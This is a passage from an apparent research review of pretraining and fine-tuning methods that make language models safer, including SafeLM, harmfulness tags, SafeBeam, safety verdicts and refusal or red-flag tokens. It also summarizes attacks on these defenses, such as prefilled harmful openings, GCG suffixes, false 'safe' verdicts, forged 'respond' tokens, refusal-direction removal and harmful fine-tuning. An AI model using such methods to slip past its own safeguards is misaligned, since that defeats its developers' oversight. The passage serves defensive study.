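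The researchers then added text to each instruction to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. In one attack, a language model revised this text over up to eight attempts, seeing only the replies. In another, they trained a separate attacker model for 40 steps. In a third, they used access to the model to optimise numerical inputs that do not have to correspond to real words. In the table of results, a concept counts as broken if its score dropped by at least 0.5 without a similar drop in fluency.

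| Model and steering method | Score before first attack | Share kept, revised text | Concepts broken, trained attacker | Share kept, numerical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, labels from examples | 1.33 | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle-3B, labels from a description | 1.16 | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned with instructions | 1.66 | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Pythia, fine-tuned with attributes | 1.26 | 73% | 11 of 33 | 36% |
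| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompting | 1.24 | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 1.22 | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

Prompting fell to 0.32 and 0.24 in the first attack. Even unsteered replies score about 0.3, so prompting lost practically all of its effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompting, though, because the steering instruction and the attacker's text were in the same user message, and a model that follows the later of two conflicting requests is not clearly malfunctioning.

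The fine-tuned Pythia models are better evidence, because they had been trained specifically to express a given concept. The instruction version started from a higher score, so it still scored 1.41 after the revised-text attack, compared with 1.23 for Mancelle-3B with labels from examples. Under the stronger attacks, it scored lower than Mancelle-3B, with 1.14 compared with 1.33 against the trained attacker and 0.56 compared with 1.06 against numerical inputs. Fine-tuning on the same replies therefore gave strong steering that was much easier to undo. Pythia also had a different architecture and pretraining corpus, so the separate channel may not explain the whole gap.

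The judge is fairly noisy. On 150 replies, its score for the concept exactly matched a human rater's 60% of the time, compared with 54% between human raters.

The protection does not extend to the model's internals. Mancelle-3B adds a set of learned vectors at 14 of its layers, and an attack that could change these freely cut the score from 1.33 to 0.38. Subtracting a concept's direction from the activations removed up to 39% of the score while the text stayed reasonably fluent. Other steering methods lost between 10% and 65% in the same test. Someone who downloads the model could also set different labels. Castillo and colleagues did not test whether further fine-tuning weakens the channel.

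### The matched control and the cost in ability

To isolate the effect of the design, the researchers compared Mancelle-400M with an ordinary decoder-only model of nearly the same size, trained on the same data with the same recipe. With labels from examples, Mancelle-400M scored 1.51. The control's best score without a collapse in fluency was 0.93, which required a separate fine-tuning run for each concept. After the attacks on the input, Mancelle-400M scored between 1.25 and 1.50, and the control scored at most 0.83.

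However, the control kept about the same percentage of its steering as Mancelle-400M did, though it started with little. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the channel makes steering stronger, but weaker evidence that it makes steering harder to undo. The experiment also had no control that had learned to follow concepts in the prompt, the approach that worked best with Pythia.

Both Mancelle models did worse than their closest counterparts on most benchmarks. Mancelle-3B answered 35.0% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 38.6% for a Pythia model fine-tuned on the same ordinary dialogues. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeated training data, since Mancelle-3B trained on the same 54 billion tokens of text nearly ten times.

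Repetition is a less convincing explanation for the smaller model, Mancelle-400M, which trained on the same documents as its control for the same number of steps. It scored 20.8% on MMLU, compared with 30.0% for the control, and solved 1.2% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 10.4%. A third model with the same decoder but no encoder scored about as well as the control, so a smaller decoder doesn't explain the loss. Part of the MMLU gap may be a problem with the answer format, since Mancelle-400M scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, but that would not account for the programming results.

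### From general concepts to harmlessness

These experiments tested control over general concepts and did not measure harmlessness. The attacks were meant to make a model drop a subject the operator wanted, whereas attacks on a safety measure are usually meant to obtain something the operator wants to prevent.

The most relevant test was steering the model away from a concept. Reversing the concept's labels suppressed it with less loss of fluency than the other methods caused. But describing in a sentence what to avoid made the model write about it more, because the description matched units related to that concept. The researchers did not try to bring the suppressed concepts back through attacks, so it is unclear whether a determined user could.

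Whether text is harmful also often depends on its purpose and detail rather than its subject. A unit for toxic chemicals could be active both in a safety manual and in instructions for making a weapon, and suppressing it would affect both. A developer could instead combine the separate channel with Korbak and colleagues' method by sending a harmfulness label through the encoder. The label would be harder to override with text, but it would still be wrong whenever the classifier that assigned it made a mistake.

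## Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals and moral lessons

A developer can rewrite harmful text before training, whereas control tokens and separate channels leave it unchanged. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues used a language model to turn moderately harmful web pages into lessons and the worst pages into refusals, then trained a model called SafeLM on the result.

Like Korbak and colleagues, Maini and colleagues object that deleting offensive pages also removes useful text, such as facts about a massacre or a common fraud. They also want the model to read about harmful subjects in context, so that it is prepared when users raise them. They compare this with how children learn about violence and injustice from adults who explain why these things are wrong. The comparison shaped their datasets, but it is not evidence that language models learn in the same way.

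### Sorting the corpus by harm

The method first gives every document a score from 0 to 5. A document gets the score of its highest-scoring part, so one violent threat in a long article is enough for a 5.

| Score | Typical content | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | Rewritten |
| 2 | Minor insults, casual medical or financial advice | Rewritten |
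| 3 | Stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, instructions for crimes | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored a sample of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Two smaller models then scored the rest. One was Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that received the same instructions as GPT-4o-mini. The other was an embedding classifier, which converts a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning and derives a score from them. Each document $x$ received the higher of the two scores:

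$$s(x) = \max\big(s_{\text{LLM}}(x),\ s_{\text{embedding}}(x)\big)$$

This rule catches more harmful text but also raises more false alarms. Among held-out texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, Qwen caught 89%, the embedding classifier 77%, and the two together 95%. Both missed 4.6% of these texts, compared with the 2.4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated, so their mistakes are partly related. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, caught 10%, though it was not designed to flag mild swearing.

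The combination was less accurate on more harmful texts. It gave a score below 3 to a quarter of the texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or higher. Some pages that should have become refusals may therefore have been gently rewritten or left unchanged.

### From a harmful page to a lesson

Llama-3.1-8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a talk, or a conversation between a parent and a child. Choosing randomly among twelve prompts kept the style varied. The prompts asked the model to keep every idea, to explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, and to make every sentence safe even when quoted alone. Early prompts asked for a summary with a disclaimer, but the summaries lost important details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked much better. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, contains over 100 billion tokens.

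One of the original pages shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Its caption describes two Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is the website's comment form. In the rewrite, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees. A parent explains that lynchings are a painful part of the country's history, links them to racism, and reminds the child that everyone deserves kindness.

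The rewrite adds moral context that the caption lacks, but the part that Maini and colleagues print omits the place, year, number of victims and souvenir trade. It also adds trees that the original doesn't mention. This is a discouraging example for a method meant to preserve knowledge.

### Refusals and moral lessons

Maini and colleagues turned pages with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines. If a page explains how to trick people into revealing their bank passwords, the user in the new version might ask for a convincing fake email from a bank. The assistant would acknowledge the request without judging the person, decline, explain that victims could lose their savings, and offer to help write a warning about such emails. They call this dataset RefuseWeb. To vary it, they replaced the words "User" and "Assistant" with personal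 names or roles such as "student" and "teacher".

Llama-3.1-8B then converted these dialogues into articles like those on educational websites. The fake bank email might become a short piece on why online fraud is wrong, with headings and no mention of an assistant. These articles, which form the Moral Education dataset, explain the principle behind a refusal without showing the refusal.

### What each step added

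SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters and follows the training recipe of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. Its corpus includes web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic textbooks. Pretraining ran for 600 billion tokens, according to the model's download page, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*.

Maini and colleagues pretrained several versions of a model on different data and gave them all the same post-training, which included examples of refusals. After post-training, all the models they compared refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, so they measured the effect of each pretraining dataset by the attack success rate (ASR) after this fine-tuning.

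| Pretraining data | ASR after benign fine-tuning | Average of nine ability tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only texts with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| The same, plus rewritten texts | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | – | – |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Training on only the safest texts made the model less safe than training on raw data, which Maini and colleagues attribute to its lack of exposure to harmful patterns. Rewriting lowered the attack success rate by 10.2 points compared with the step before, adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and adding moral education lowered it by another 5.1. Maini and colleagues describe moral education as the step with the largest gain, but it had the smallest of these three.

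The ability scores give little support to the argument that deleting harmful texts loses knowledge. Average accuracy hardly changed when the model was trained on only the safest texts. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell by 0.6 points, and adding the rewritten texts lowered it by another 1.6. But trivia questions may rarely touch on harmful subjects, so the test could miss a loss of knowledge about them.

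In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reused the same datasets at the same scale and got a different result. Their model trained only on safe text answered 6.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for a model that had the safety data from the start. However, a model that received the safety data only for the last 40% of pretraining scored 5.8%. It is therefore still unclear whether rewriting preserves facts that deletion would lose.

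Tests of the base models give stronger evidence that the data changed the model's behaviour before any post-training. Base models do not reliably answer requests, so Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for the models to continue. The standard base model produced harmful continuations for 44% of them and SafeLM for 11%. Neither model had been post-trained, so refusals learned at that stage cannot explain the difference.

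### The fall from 38.8% to 8.4%

The abstract of *Safety Pretraining* reports that attack success rate (ASR) fell from 38.8% to 8.4% on standard safety benchmarks. Both figures come from models that had undergone benign fine-tuning, which the abstract does not mention. Right after post-training, the standard model also had an ASR near zero, so the comparison measures how well refusals survive further training.

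The new datasets alone lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 38.8% to 20.0%. Adding a harmfulness tag to the pretraining text and using SafeBeam, a decoding method that avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag, lowered it further to 8.4%. A developer who used the datasets with ordinary decoding should therefore expect a result closer to 20% than to 8%.

### Kind, amount and format

Each step of the experiment added both a new kind of text and more text about safety. Maini and colleagues did not report a version with refusals but no rewritten pages, or one with extra refusals in place of the moral lessons. The lessons were made from the refusal dialogues, so they cover the same subjects. The 5.1-point gain after adding the lessons could come from the moral reasoning or just from more training on those subjects.

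Sam and colleagues introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never, so their models saw different amounts. With ordinary decoding, the safest base models were those that started after 20% or 60%, although they saw less safety data than the model that started immediately. The model that never received any was the least safe. More safety data is therefore not always better, but a later start also moves the data closer to the end of training, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of amount.

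The format is another possible explanation. A typical RefuseWeb document is a harmful request followed by a polite refusal, which is almost exactly the behavior the safety tests measure. A model could learn this pattern without learning much about harm. The moral lessons are some evidence against this, because they contain no dialogues but still lowered the ASR further. A cleaner experiment would change only the format. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses this design for compassion towards animals, with one dataset of ordinary documents and another of questions and answers with similar content.

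Documents can also resemble a test without being dialogues. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies how stories about AI systems affect a model trained on them. For each question in one part of its evaluation, the researchers generated several documents about an AI in a similar situation. These documents total about a billion tokens. A good score on those questions could partly reflect familiarity with the situations, so researchers need to test the model on situations the documents do not cover to show that it has learned a more general lesson.

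Li and colleagues tested the published SafeLM under harder conditions. It refused nearly all plain harmful requests, but it was vulnerable when attackers supplied the first words of a harmful answer or added an optimised string of text to the prompt. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised its ASR above 75%, or above 60% with SafeBeam, even though they had mixed in a few of the model's original post-training examples. A model with ordinary pretraining also exceeded 75%. The new data may therefore protect refusals from accidental damage but not from deliberate removal.

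### Rewriting without a lesson

Other researchers rewrite text only to remove offensive content, without adding an explanation or a moral. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from a notoriously abusive section of the forum 4chan. The messages' average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. The rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals and more varied than conversations the same model invented from scratch.

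To check whether useful facts survived, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Gemini model on the rewritten messages and quizzed it on facts from the originals. It answered 92% of the questions correctly. That score may be too high, because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions while rewriting the messages, and any fact it overlooked could be missing from both the rewrite and the quiz.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, control the rewriting more closely. They train a small model on hate speech and run it alongside the model that does the rewriting. When the small model finds a word much more likely than the rewriting model does, their method makes that word less probable. They generate several versions $y$ of each original text $a$ and choose the one with the highest score:

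$$\text{Score}(a, y) = \lambda\,\big(1 - t(y)\big) + (1 - \lambda)\, s(a, y)$$

$t$ is the toxicity of the new version, $s$ is its similarity in meaning to the original, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to low toxicity. Suppose one version has a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.6, and another has a toxicity of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the more toxic version scores higher, 0.80 to 0.78. With $\lambda = 0.7$, the cleaner one scores higher, 0.85 to 0.76. A higher $\lambda$ can therefore favor a cleaner version that keeps less of the original meaning.

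Shao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older model, on the rewritten hate speech. The share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 42% to 18%. Because GPT2-XL had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, the experiment does not show what would happen if a model trained on the rewritten text from the start.

Rewriting can also be less effective than deletion. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the two in small models trained on a corpus where 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Rewriting these sentences slightly improved performance but reduced social bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting model introduced biases of its own. Deleting them reduced bias much more but slightly harmed performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much, so the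 smaller corpus does not explain the reduction in bias. The better treatment may be different for compliance with harmful requests, which Maini and colleagues measured.

### Rewriting only the continuation

Rewriting a whole document as a lesson removes the harmful original from the training data, so the model may get little practice at responding well to harmful text, which was also an objection to deletion. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, avoid this by keeping the harmful beginning of a passage and changing only what comes next.

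Tan and colleagues split documents into chunks of 128 tokens. Suppose several people in a forum thread insult a politician, and the next chunk contains another insult. A stronger model might replace that chunk with a comment that criticises the politician's policies. The model in training still reads the earlier insults, but it learns to continue them with something harmless. The rewriting model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, initially refused to work on unsafe text, so they trained it with rewards for copying safe chunks exactly and for making unsafe ones safe and coherent.

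They also use reinforcement learning during pretraining. The model in training writes its own continuations, and a judge model scores them for safety and quality, along with the original chunk, the rewrite or both. In one variant, the model trains on the best candidate with the ordinary loss. In another, it trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the best candidate as the preferred response and the worst as the rejected one. The judge mostly picks the original or the rewrite early in training because the model's own text is poor, but it picks the model's text more often as training continues.

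Tan and colleagues tested these methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama model, both training it from scratch and starting from a pretrained version. The safety score in the table is an average over five test sets, and higher is better. The quality score is how often a judge preferred the model's continuation of ordinary text to the original pretrained Llama's.

| Starting point | Training | Safety | Quality |
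|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Original text | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| From scratch | Rewritten chunks | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| From scratch | Better of the rewrite and the model's own text | 97.5 | 32.4% |
| Pretrained Llama | None | 76.9 | 50.0% |
| Pretrained Llama | Original text | 75.5 | 54.5% |
| Pretrained Llama | Rewritten chunks | 86.5 | 52.7% |
| Pretrained Llama | The model's own text, without a judge | 99.5 | 2.0% |
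| Pretrained Llama | DPO on the original and 16 of the model's own texts | 91.1 | 73.6% |

In training from scratch, the rewritten chunks provided nearly all of the safety gain, and the judge mainly improved quality. When training started from the pretrained model, a method without rewrites had the best safety score among those whose quality did not collapse. Adding rewrites as another candidate lowered that score from 91.1 to 88.9. Rewrites therefore seem most useful early on, before a model can write acceptable continuations itself.

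The safety scores can be misleading on their own. The highest, 99.5, went to a model whose output had degraded into meaningless but harmless strings of words and symbols. A similar effect may explain why the model trained from scratch on unsafe text scored higher than the pretrained Llama. After its short training run, the from-scratch model wrote so poorly that it may have failed to produce coherent harmful text.

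The average also obscures weaker results on harmful requests. DPO raised the safety score from 68.0 to 93.4 on passages from the web corpus, but only from 39.5 to 49.0 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which contains harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. These models were not trained to answer requests, and Tan and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through later fine-tuning, so their results are not comparable with SafeLM's ASR of 20.0%.

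Tan and colleagues acknowledge that users do not always want safe continuations, for example when a film script needs a villain who makes threats. They suggest training the model on both safe and unsafe continuations and using control tokens to choose between them, which would combine rewriting with the labels that Korbak and colleagues used.

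## Training the model to predict the harm label itself

A control token tells the model what kind of text to write next. If the label comes after the text instead, the model has to work out from the text whether it is harmful. For a text $x$ and a label $c$, control tokens teach the model

$$p(x \mid c),$$

the probability of the text given the label. Predicting the label teaches it

$$p(c \mid x),$$

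the probability of the label given the text. A safety classifier estimates this too, but here the language model does it with the same parameters that write the text, and it can apply the estimate to its own output.

Bayes' rule converts the probability of a text given a label into the probability of the label given the text. Suppose 2% of sentences are harmful, and a model with control tokens assigns a certain sentence 100 times as much probability after a "bad" token as after a "good" one. The sentence is then 67% likely to be harmful. Keskar and colleagues used CTRL this way to guess the source of a text, but the calculation requires scoring the whole text once for every possible label. A model that has learned to predict the label outputs the label's probability directly, as a next-token probability.

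Korbak and colleagues' models also learned to predict labels, but each label came before its sentence, so the models could only use the earlier text to predict whether the next sentence would be harmful.

### SafeLM's harmfulness tag

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues insert a special token, the harmfulness tag, only into passages that their scoring marked as unsafe. They place tags at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length, so a 400-token passage gets about 20. The model learns to predict the tags like any other token, so the loss function doesn't change.

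Sam and colleagues describe the insertion as a 5% chance at each position, which puts a ceiling on the tag's probability. A model that is certain a passage is harmful should expect a tag next about 5% of the time. If it is less certain, the probability should shrink in proportion:

$$p(\text{tag} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times p(\text{harmful passage} \mid \text{text so far})$$

A tag probability of 0.04 would then mean that the passage is about 80% likely to be harmful, and one of 0.001 would mean 2%.

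Tags are placed at random in harmful text and never in safe text, so after the first tag in a passage, the model can predict the later ones without looking for harm in the words. A lack of tags also suggests that a passage is safe, because a harmful passage in the training corpus has only a 13% chance of running for 40 tokens without one. But a user's prompt contains no tags even when it is harmful. If its words alone make it 90% likely to be harmful, a model that has learned the pattern perfectly should lower this estimate to 54% after 40 untagged tokens. Maini and colleagues included a small share of tagged responses in post-training so that the tag would keep its meaning in dialogues.

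They tested tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, alongside the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. The 5% version had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) after benign fine-tuning. They see 5% as a compromise between keeping the tag rare and giving the model enough examples of it. At 10%, a tag interrupts the text about every ten tokens.

### SafeBeam

The tag does not make the output safer by itself, because harmful text in the corpus simply continues after it. SafeBeam uses the tag's probability to choose between possible continuations. It is a version of beam search, a standard decoding method that develops several candidate texts in parallel. Each step works as follows:

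1. Extend every current candidate with several of its likeliest next tokens.
2. For each extended candidate, compute the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Of the rest, keep the candidates with the highest overall probability, up to a fixed number, and return to the first step.

In this example with invented numbers, the text so far is "My neighbour kept me awake all night, so I will", and the method keeps one candidate per step.

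| Next word | Probability of the candidate | Probability that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack | 0.40 | 0.030 | Discarded as too risky |
| confront | 0.30 | 0.012 | Discarded as too risky |
| ignore | 0.20 | 0.004 | Kept |
| forgive | 0.10 | 0.001 | Discarded as less likely than "ignore" |

Ordinary beam search would have continued with "attack". SafeBeam continues with "ignore" and repeats the procedure for the word after it.

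SafeBeam only ranks candidates, so it discards half of them regardless of how harmful they are. In a soup recipe, every tag probability might be close to zero, but SafeBeam could discard the most likely wording. If all four candidates were harmful, it would still keep one, so it needs at least one harmless candidate. Ranking does avoid the problem with untagged prompts. All candidates have the same length at each step, so the lack of tags lowers every estimate without changing their order.

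Sam and colleagues ran SafeBeam with 10 candidates and responses of up to 256 tokens. Generation stopped if the model produced the harmfulness tag. They suggest that a developer could then show the user a standard refusal.

Delaying the safety data helped with ordinary decoding but not with SafeBeam. Both before and after post-training, the safest models under SafeBeam were those trained with the tags and other safety data from the start. Sam and colleagues suggest that longer training with the tags makes the tag's probability more reliable.

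An early start was less helpful against GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. With SafeBeam, models that started after 20% or 60% of pretraining resisted GCG significantly better than those that started immediately. With ordinary decoding, the starting time made no noticeable difference.

### A verdict after every segment

Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP), the method of Li and colleagues, puts labels at regular intervals, each directly after the text it describes. They prepare the corpus in six steps:

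1. Split each document into sentences.
2. Join neighbouring sentences into segments of up to about 100 words, and cut any sentence that is longer than that.
3. Score each segment with Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters.
4. Write the verdict after the segment, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as "violent".
5. After every unsafe verdict, add the end-of-text token, which makes a model stop when it generates it.
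6. Put the segments back together in their original order.

In a long forum thread, 100 words of football gossip would have a "safe" verdict after them. If the next 100 words were threats against a referee, an "unsafe" verdict and the end-of-text token would follow. With $s_i$ for the $i$-th segment and $v_i$ for its verdict, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{SRP}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log p_\theta(s_i \mid \text{earlier text}) + \log p_\theta(v_i \mid \text{earlier text}, s_i) \Big]$$

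The model first predicts the segment without conditioning on its label, then predicts the label conditioned on the segment. This reverses the order used in Korbak and colleagues' loss.

Post-training uses the same format. Each response opens with a verdict on the user's request, and further verdicts follow each segment of the response. The loss covers the response and all the verdicts but not the request. When Li and colleagues used verdicts in pretraining but not in post-training, the model was no safer under attack than one trained without any verdicts.

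#### Why the position matters

Li and colleagues criticise SafeLM's tags because a randomly placed tag may come before the harmful content it is meant to mark. In a violent story, for example, the first tag might follow a description of an empty street, before any violence occurs. Such a tag does not describe the text before it, so the model gets little training in judging what it has just read or written.

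The criticism is fair, but it matters less for SafeBeam, which has to predict whether a text will become harmful. A tag placed before the harmful content helps train that prediction.

Random tags are much less useful with ordinary decoding. Even when the model identifies a passage as harmful with certainty, it should give the tag a probability of only about 5%. A decoder that always picks the most likely token would rarely produce the tag. Random sampling would eventually produce it, but the model has learned to continue the harmful text afterwards.

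In SRP, the model predicts a safety verdict after every segment. If "unsafe" is more likely than "safe", ordinary decoding is enough to stop the response, because the end-of-text token follows an "unsafe" verdict.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to break into a car, and an attacker begins the model's answer with the start of a numbered list. The model finishes a muddled first step about making a wedge, then writes an unsafe verdict with the category "non-violent illegal acts" and stops. Some harmful text can therefore appear before the verdict, though in this case it would not have helped anyone break into a car.

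### Results under attack

Li and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then post-trained them on part of Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and responses that includes safety examples. The baseline used the same data without verdicts. They also tested the published SafeLM, which has the same size and architecture.

All three models refused nearly every plain harmful request, so the differences appeared only under attack. One attack gave the model the first 20 characters of a harmful answer to each of 330 requests and let it continue. The other was GCG, on requests from the DirectHarm4 and AdvBench test sets. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each response complied, under instructions to count even vague or partial help as compliance. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs).

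| Model | Supplied opening | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| SafeLM | 60.9% | 24.9% | 23.6% |
| SRP | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| SRP with hints | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

In the last row's variant, each verdict comes with a hint of about 15 words on what the next segment will contain. A 20-billion-parameter model wrote the hints for the whole corpus. Li and colleagues intended the hints to connect neighbouring segments, but do not establish why they made attacks less successful.

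SafeLM did little better than the baseline, and on DirectHarm4 it did slightly worse. The comparison between SafeLM and SRP is loose, however, because SafeLM had different post-training and about six times as much pretraining data. Its figures also appear to come from ordinary decoding, which does not use the model's harmfulness tag.

The comparison with the baseline is fairer, but it combines the effects of verdicts in pretraining and post-training. A model that saw verdicts only in post-training had an attack success rate of 17.7% when attackers supplied the opening, so much of the improvement did not require changing the pretraining corpus.

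Li and colleagues also counted refusals without the judge, by searching the responses for phrases such as "I'm sorry". With a supplied opening, the baseline failed to refuse 91.9% of requests and SRP failed to refuse 10.9%. The judge counted only 64.2% of the baseline's responses as compliance. A small model can fail to refuse and still give no harmful help, for instance by writing something incoherent.

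An attack on SRP can succeed if the model leaves out the verdict or labels harmful text as safe. The SRP models rarely left out the verdict, even under attack, so wrong verdicts seem to be the main weakness.

An attacker might exploit this by supplying a false "safe" verdict. Li and colleagues tried something similar only in an artificial medical setting, where the ASR was 3.6% when the response opened with an ordinary word and 7.6% when it opened with a "safe" marker. The attacks in the table did not specifically target the verdicts, so attacks that do could succeed more often.

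#### Before post-training, and at other sizes

The verdicts already reduced harmful output in the base models. When Li and colleagues had these models continue the openings of harmful texts, 9.9% of the baseline's continuations were harmful, compared with 2.9% for SRP and 1.0% for SRP with hints. Maini and colleagues' standard base model had scored 44% on the same test set, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

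Li and colleagues repeated the attacks on models with 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. SRP had the lowest ASR at every size, and its ASR was still low in the largest model. Even that model is small by current standards, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work in a model that can give expert help with something dangerous.

The verdicts had little effect on general ability. SRP averaged 46.8% on six tests of knowledge and language understanding, compared with 47.6% for the baseline.

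#### How often to insert a verdict

Li and colleagues tested the spacing of the verdicts by training 360-million-parameter models on 25 billion tokens, with the same maximum segment length in pretraining and post-training.

| Maximum segment length | Supplied opening | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 21.2% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| 200 words | 27.0% | 29.8% | 22.0% |
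| 300 words | 39.4% | 24.2% | 30.7% |
| 1,000 words | 33.0% | 6.4% | 23.8% |

Segments of 100 words gave the lowest ASR on all three tests, and Li and colleagues conclude that frequent verdicts keep the model sensitive to harm. But ASR did not rise steadily with segment length, and 1,000-word segments had a lower ASR than 300-word segments on every test. The results support choosing 100 words but are too irregular to show how safety depends on the spacing of verdicts in general. Li and colleagues did not test shorter segments.

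### Tokens that a model learns in fine-tuning

A developer can also teach a finished model to predict such labels, which takes much less compute than pretraining a new one. *Safety Pretraining* reports that tags learned this way are less robust to later fine-tuning, but they can still be useful in a model that nobody trains further.

#### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on responses that began with either a "refuse" or a "respond" token. After reading a request, the model assigns a probability to each token. The operator sets a threshold $T$, and the response starts with "refuse" if

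$$p(\text{refuse} \mid \text{request}) > T$$

If a request has a refusal probability of 0.3, the model refuses it at a threshold of 0.1 and answers it at a threshold of 0.5. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the model. The model then conditions the rest of its response on the chosen token, as it would with a control token.

The training and test data came from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline because, for example, they are dangerous, lack necessary information, or ask for the model's personal feelings. The dataset also contains similar requests that the model should answer. In ordinary use, without a threshold, adding the two tokens reduced wrongful refusals of these similar requests from 18.2% to 13.3%. The model also refused slightly more of the requests that it should decline.

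Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised wrongful refusals to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues got a better result with a separate token for each reason to refuse. They lowered the threshold to 0.1 for only two of these tokens, which cover questions with no settled answer and questions that treat the model as a person. Refusals in these categories rose by about 8 and 5 percentage points, while wrongful refusals stayed at about 12%.

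A response does not always match the token it begins with. The judge model classified 29 of the 1,048 responses that began with "refuse" as answers, and 46 of the 323 that began with "respond" as refusals. Many of the 29 answers were harmless, such as a statement that the model has no opinions followed by a summary of the scientific consensus.

The model chooses its refusal token before writing the response, so it cannot use the token to flag harm that appears later. Jain and colleagues also point out that an attacker could put the "respond" token at the start of the response. A company can prevent this by keeping the token out of users' input, as it can with control tokens.

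#### Red-flag tokens

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained three models to predict a special token at any point in a harmful response. The models had 3 to 7 billion parameters or thereabouts and had already been through ordinary safety training. For each harmful response in the training data, the method picks a random position $i$ for the red-flag token, usually near the beginning. The loss has three parts:

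$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{flag}} + \alpha_2 D_{\text{after}} + \alpha_3 D_{\text{harmless}}$$

The constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ set the weight of each part. $L_{\text{flag}}$ rewards the model for giving the token a high probability at every position up to $i$, apart from an optional gap at the start:

$$L_{\text{flag}} = -\sum_{j=k}^{i} \log p_\theta(\text{flag} \mid \text{request}, \text{response before } j)$$

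where $k$ is the first position that counts. Unlike SafeLM's tag, which appears at only 5% of positions, the red-flag token can therefore reach a probability close to 1.

The other two parts measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. $D_{\text{after}}$ covers the rest of the harmful response after the token, and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ covers ordinary conversations. Together, all the parts teach the model to add a warning without otherwise changing what it writes.

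The company running the model can monitor the token's probability and withhold a response when that probability exceeds a threshold, which was 0.1% for two models and 1% for the third. In tests on 159 harmful requests, Xhonneux and colleagues counted either a refusal or a flag as a successful defence. The models stopped nearly all attacks that supplied the opening of an answer or sampled up to 16 responses to the same request. Their general ability barely changed. The flag also worked in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens, although training had used only single exchanges.

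Xhonneux and colleagues also trained versions that predicted the flag only at the start of a response. These did about as well against both attacks, so predicting the flag throughout the response added little protection against them.

Stronger attacks used access to the model's internals. Removing the activation direction associated with refusal suppressed the flag in two of the three models, Mistral and Phi-3.5, but not in Llama 3.2 3B. Even when the flag appears, someone running a downloaded copy can ignore it, because the model has learned to finish the harmful answer after it.

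## Removing harmful text from the corpus

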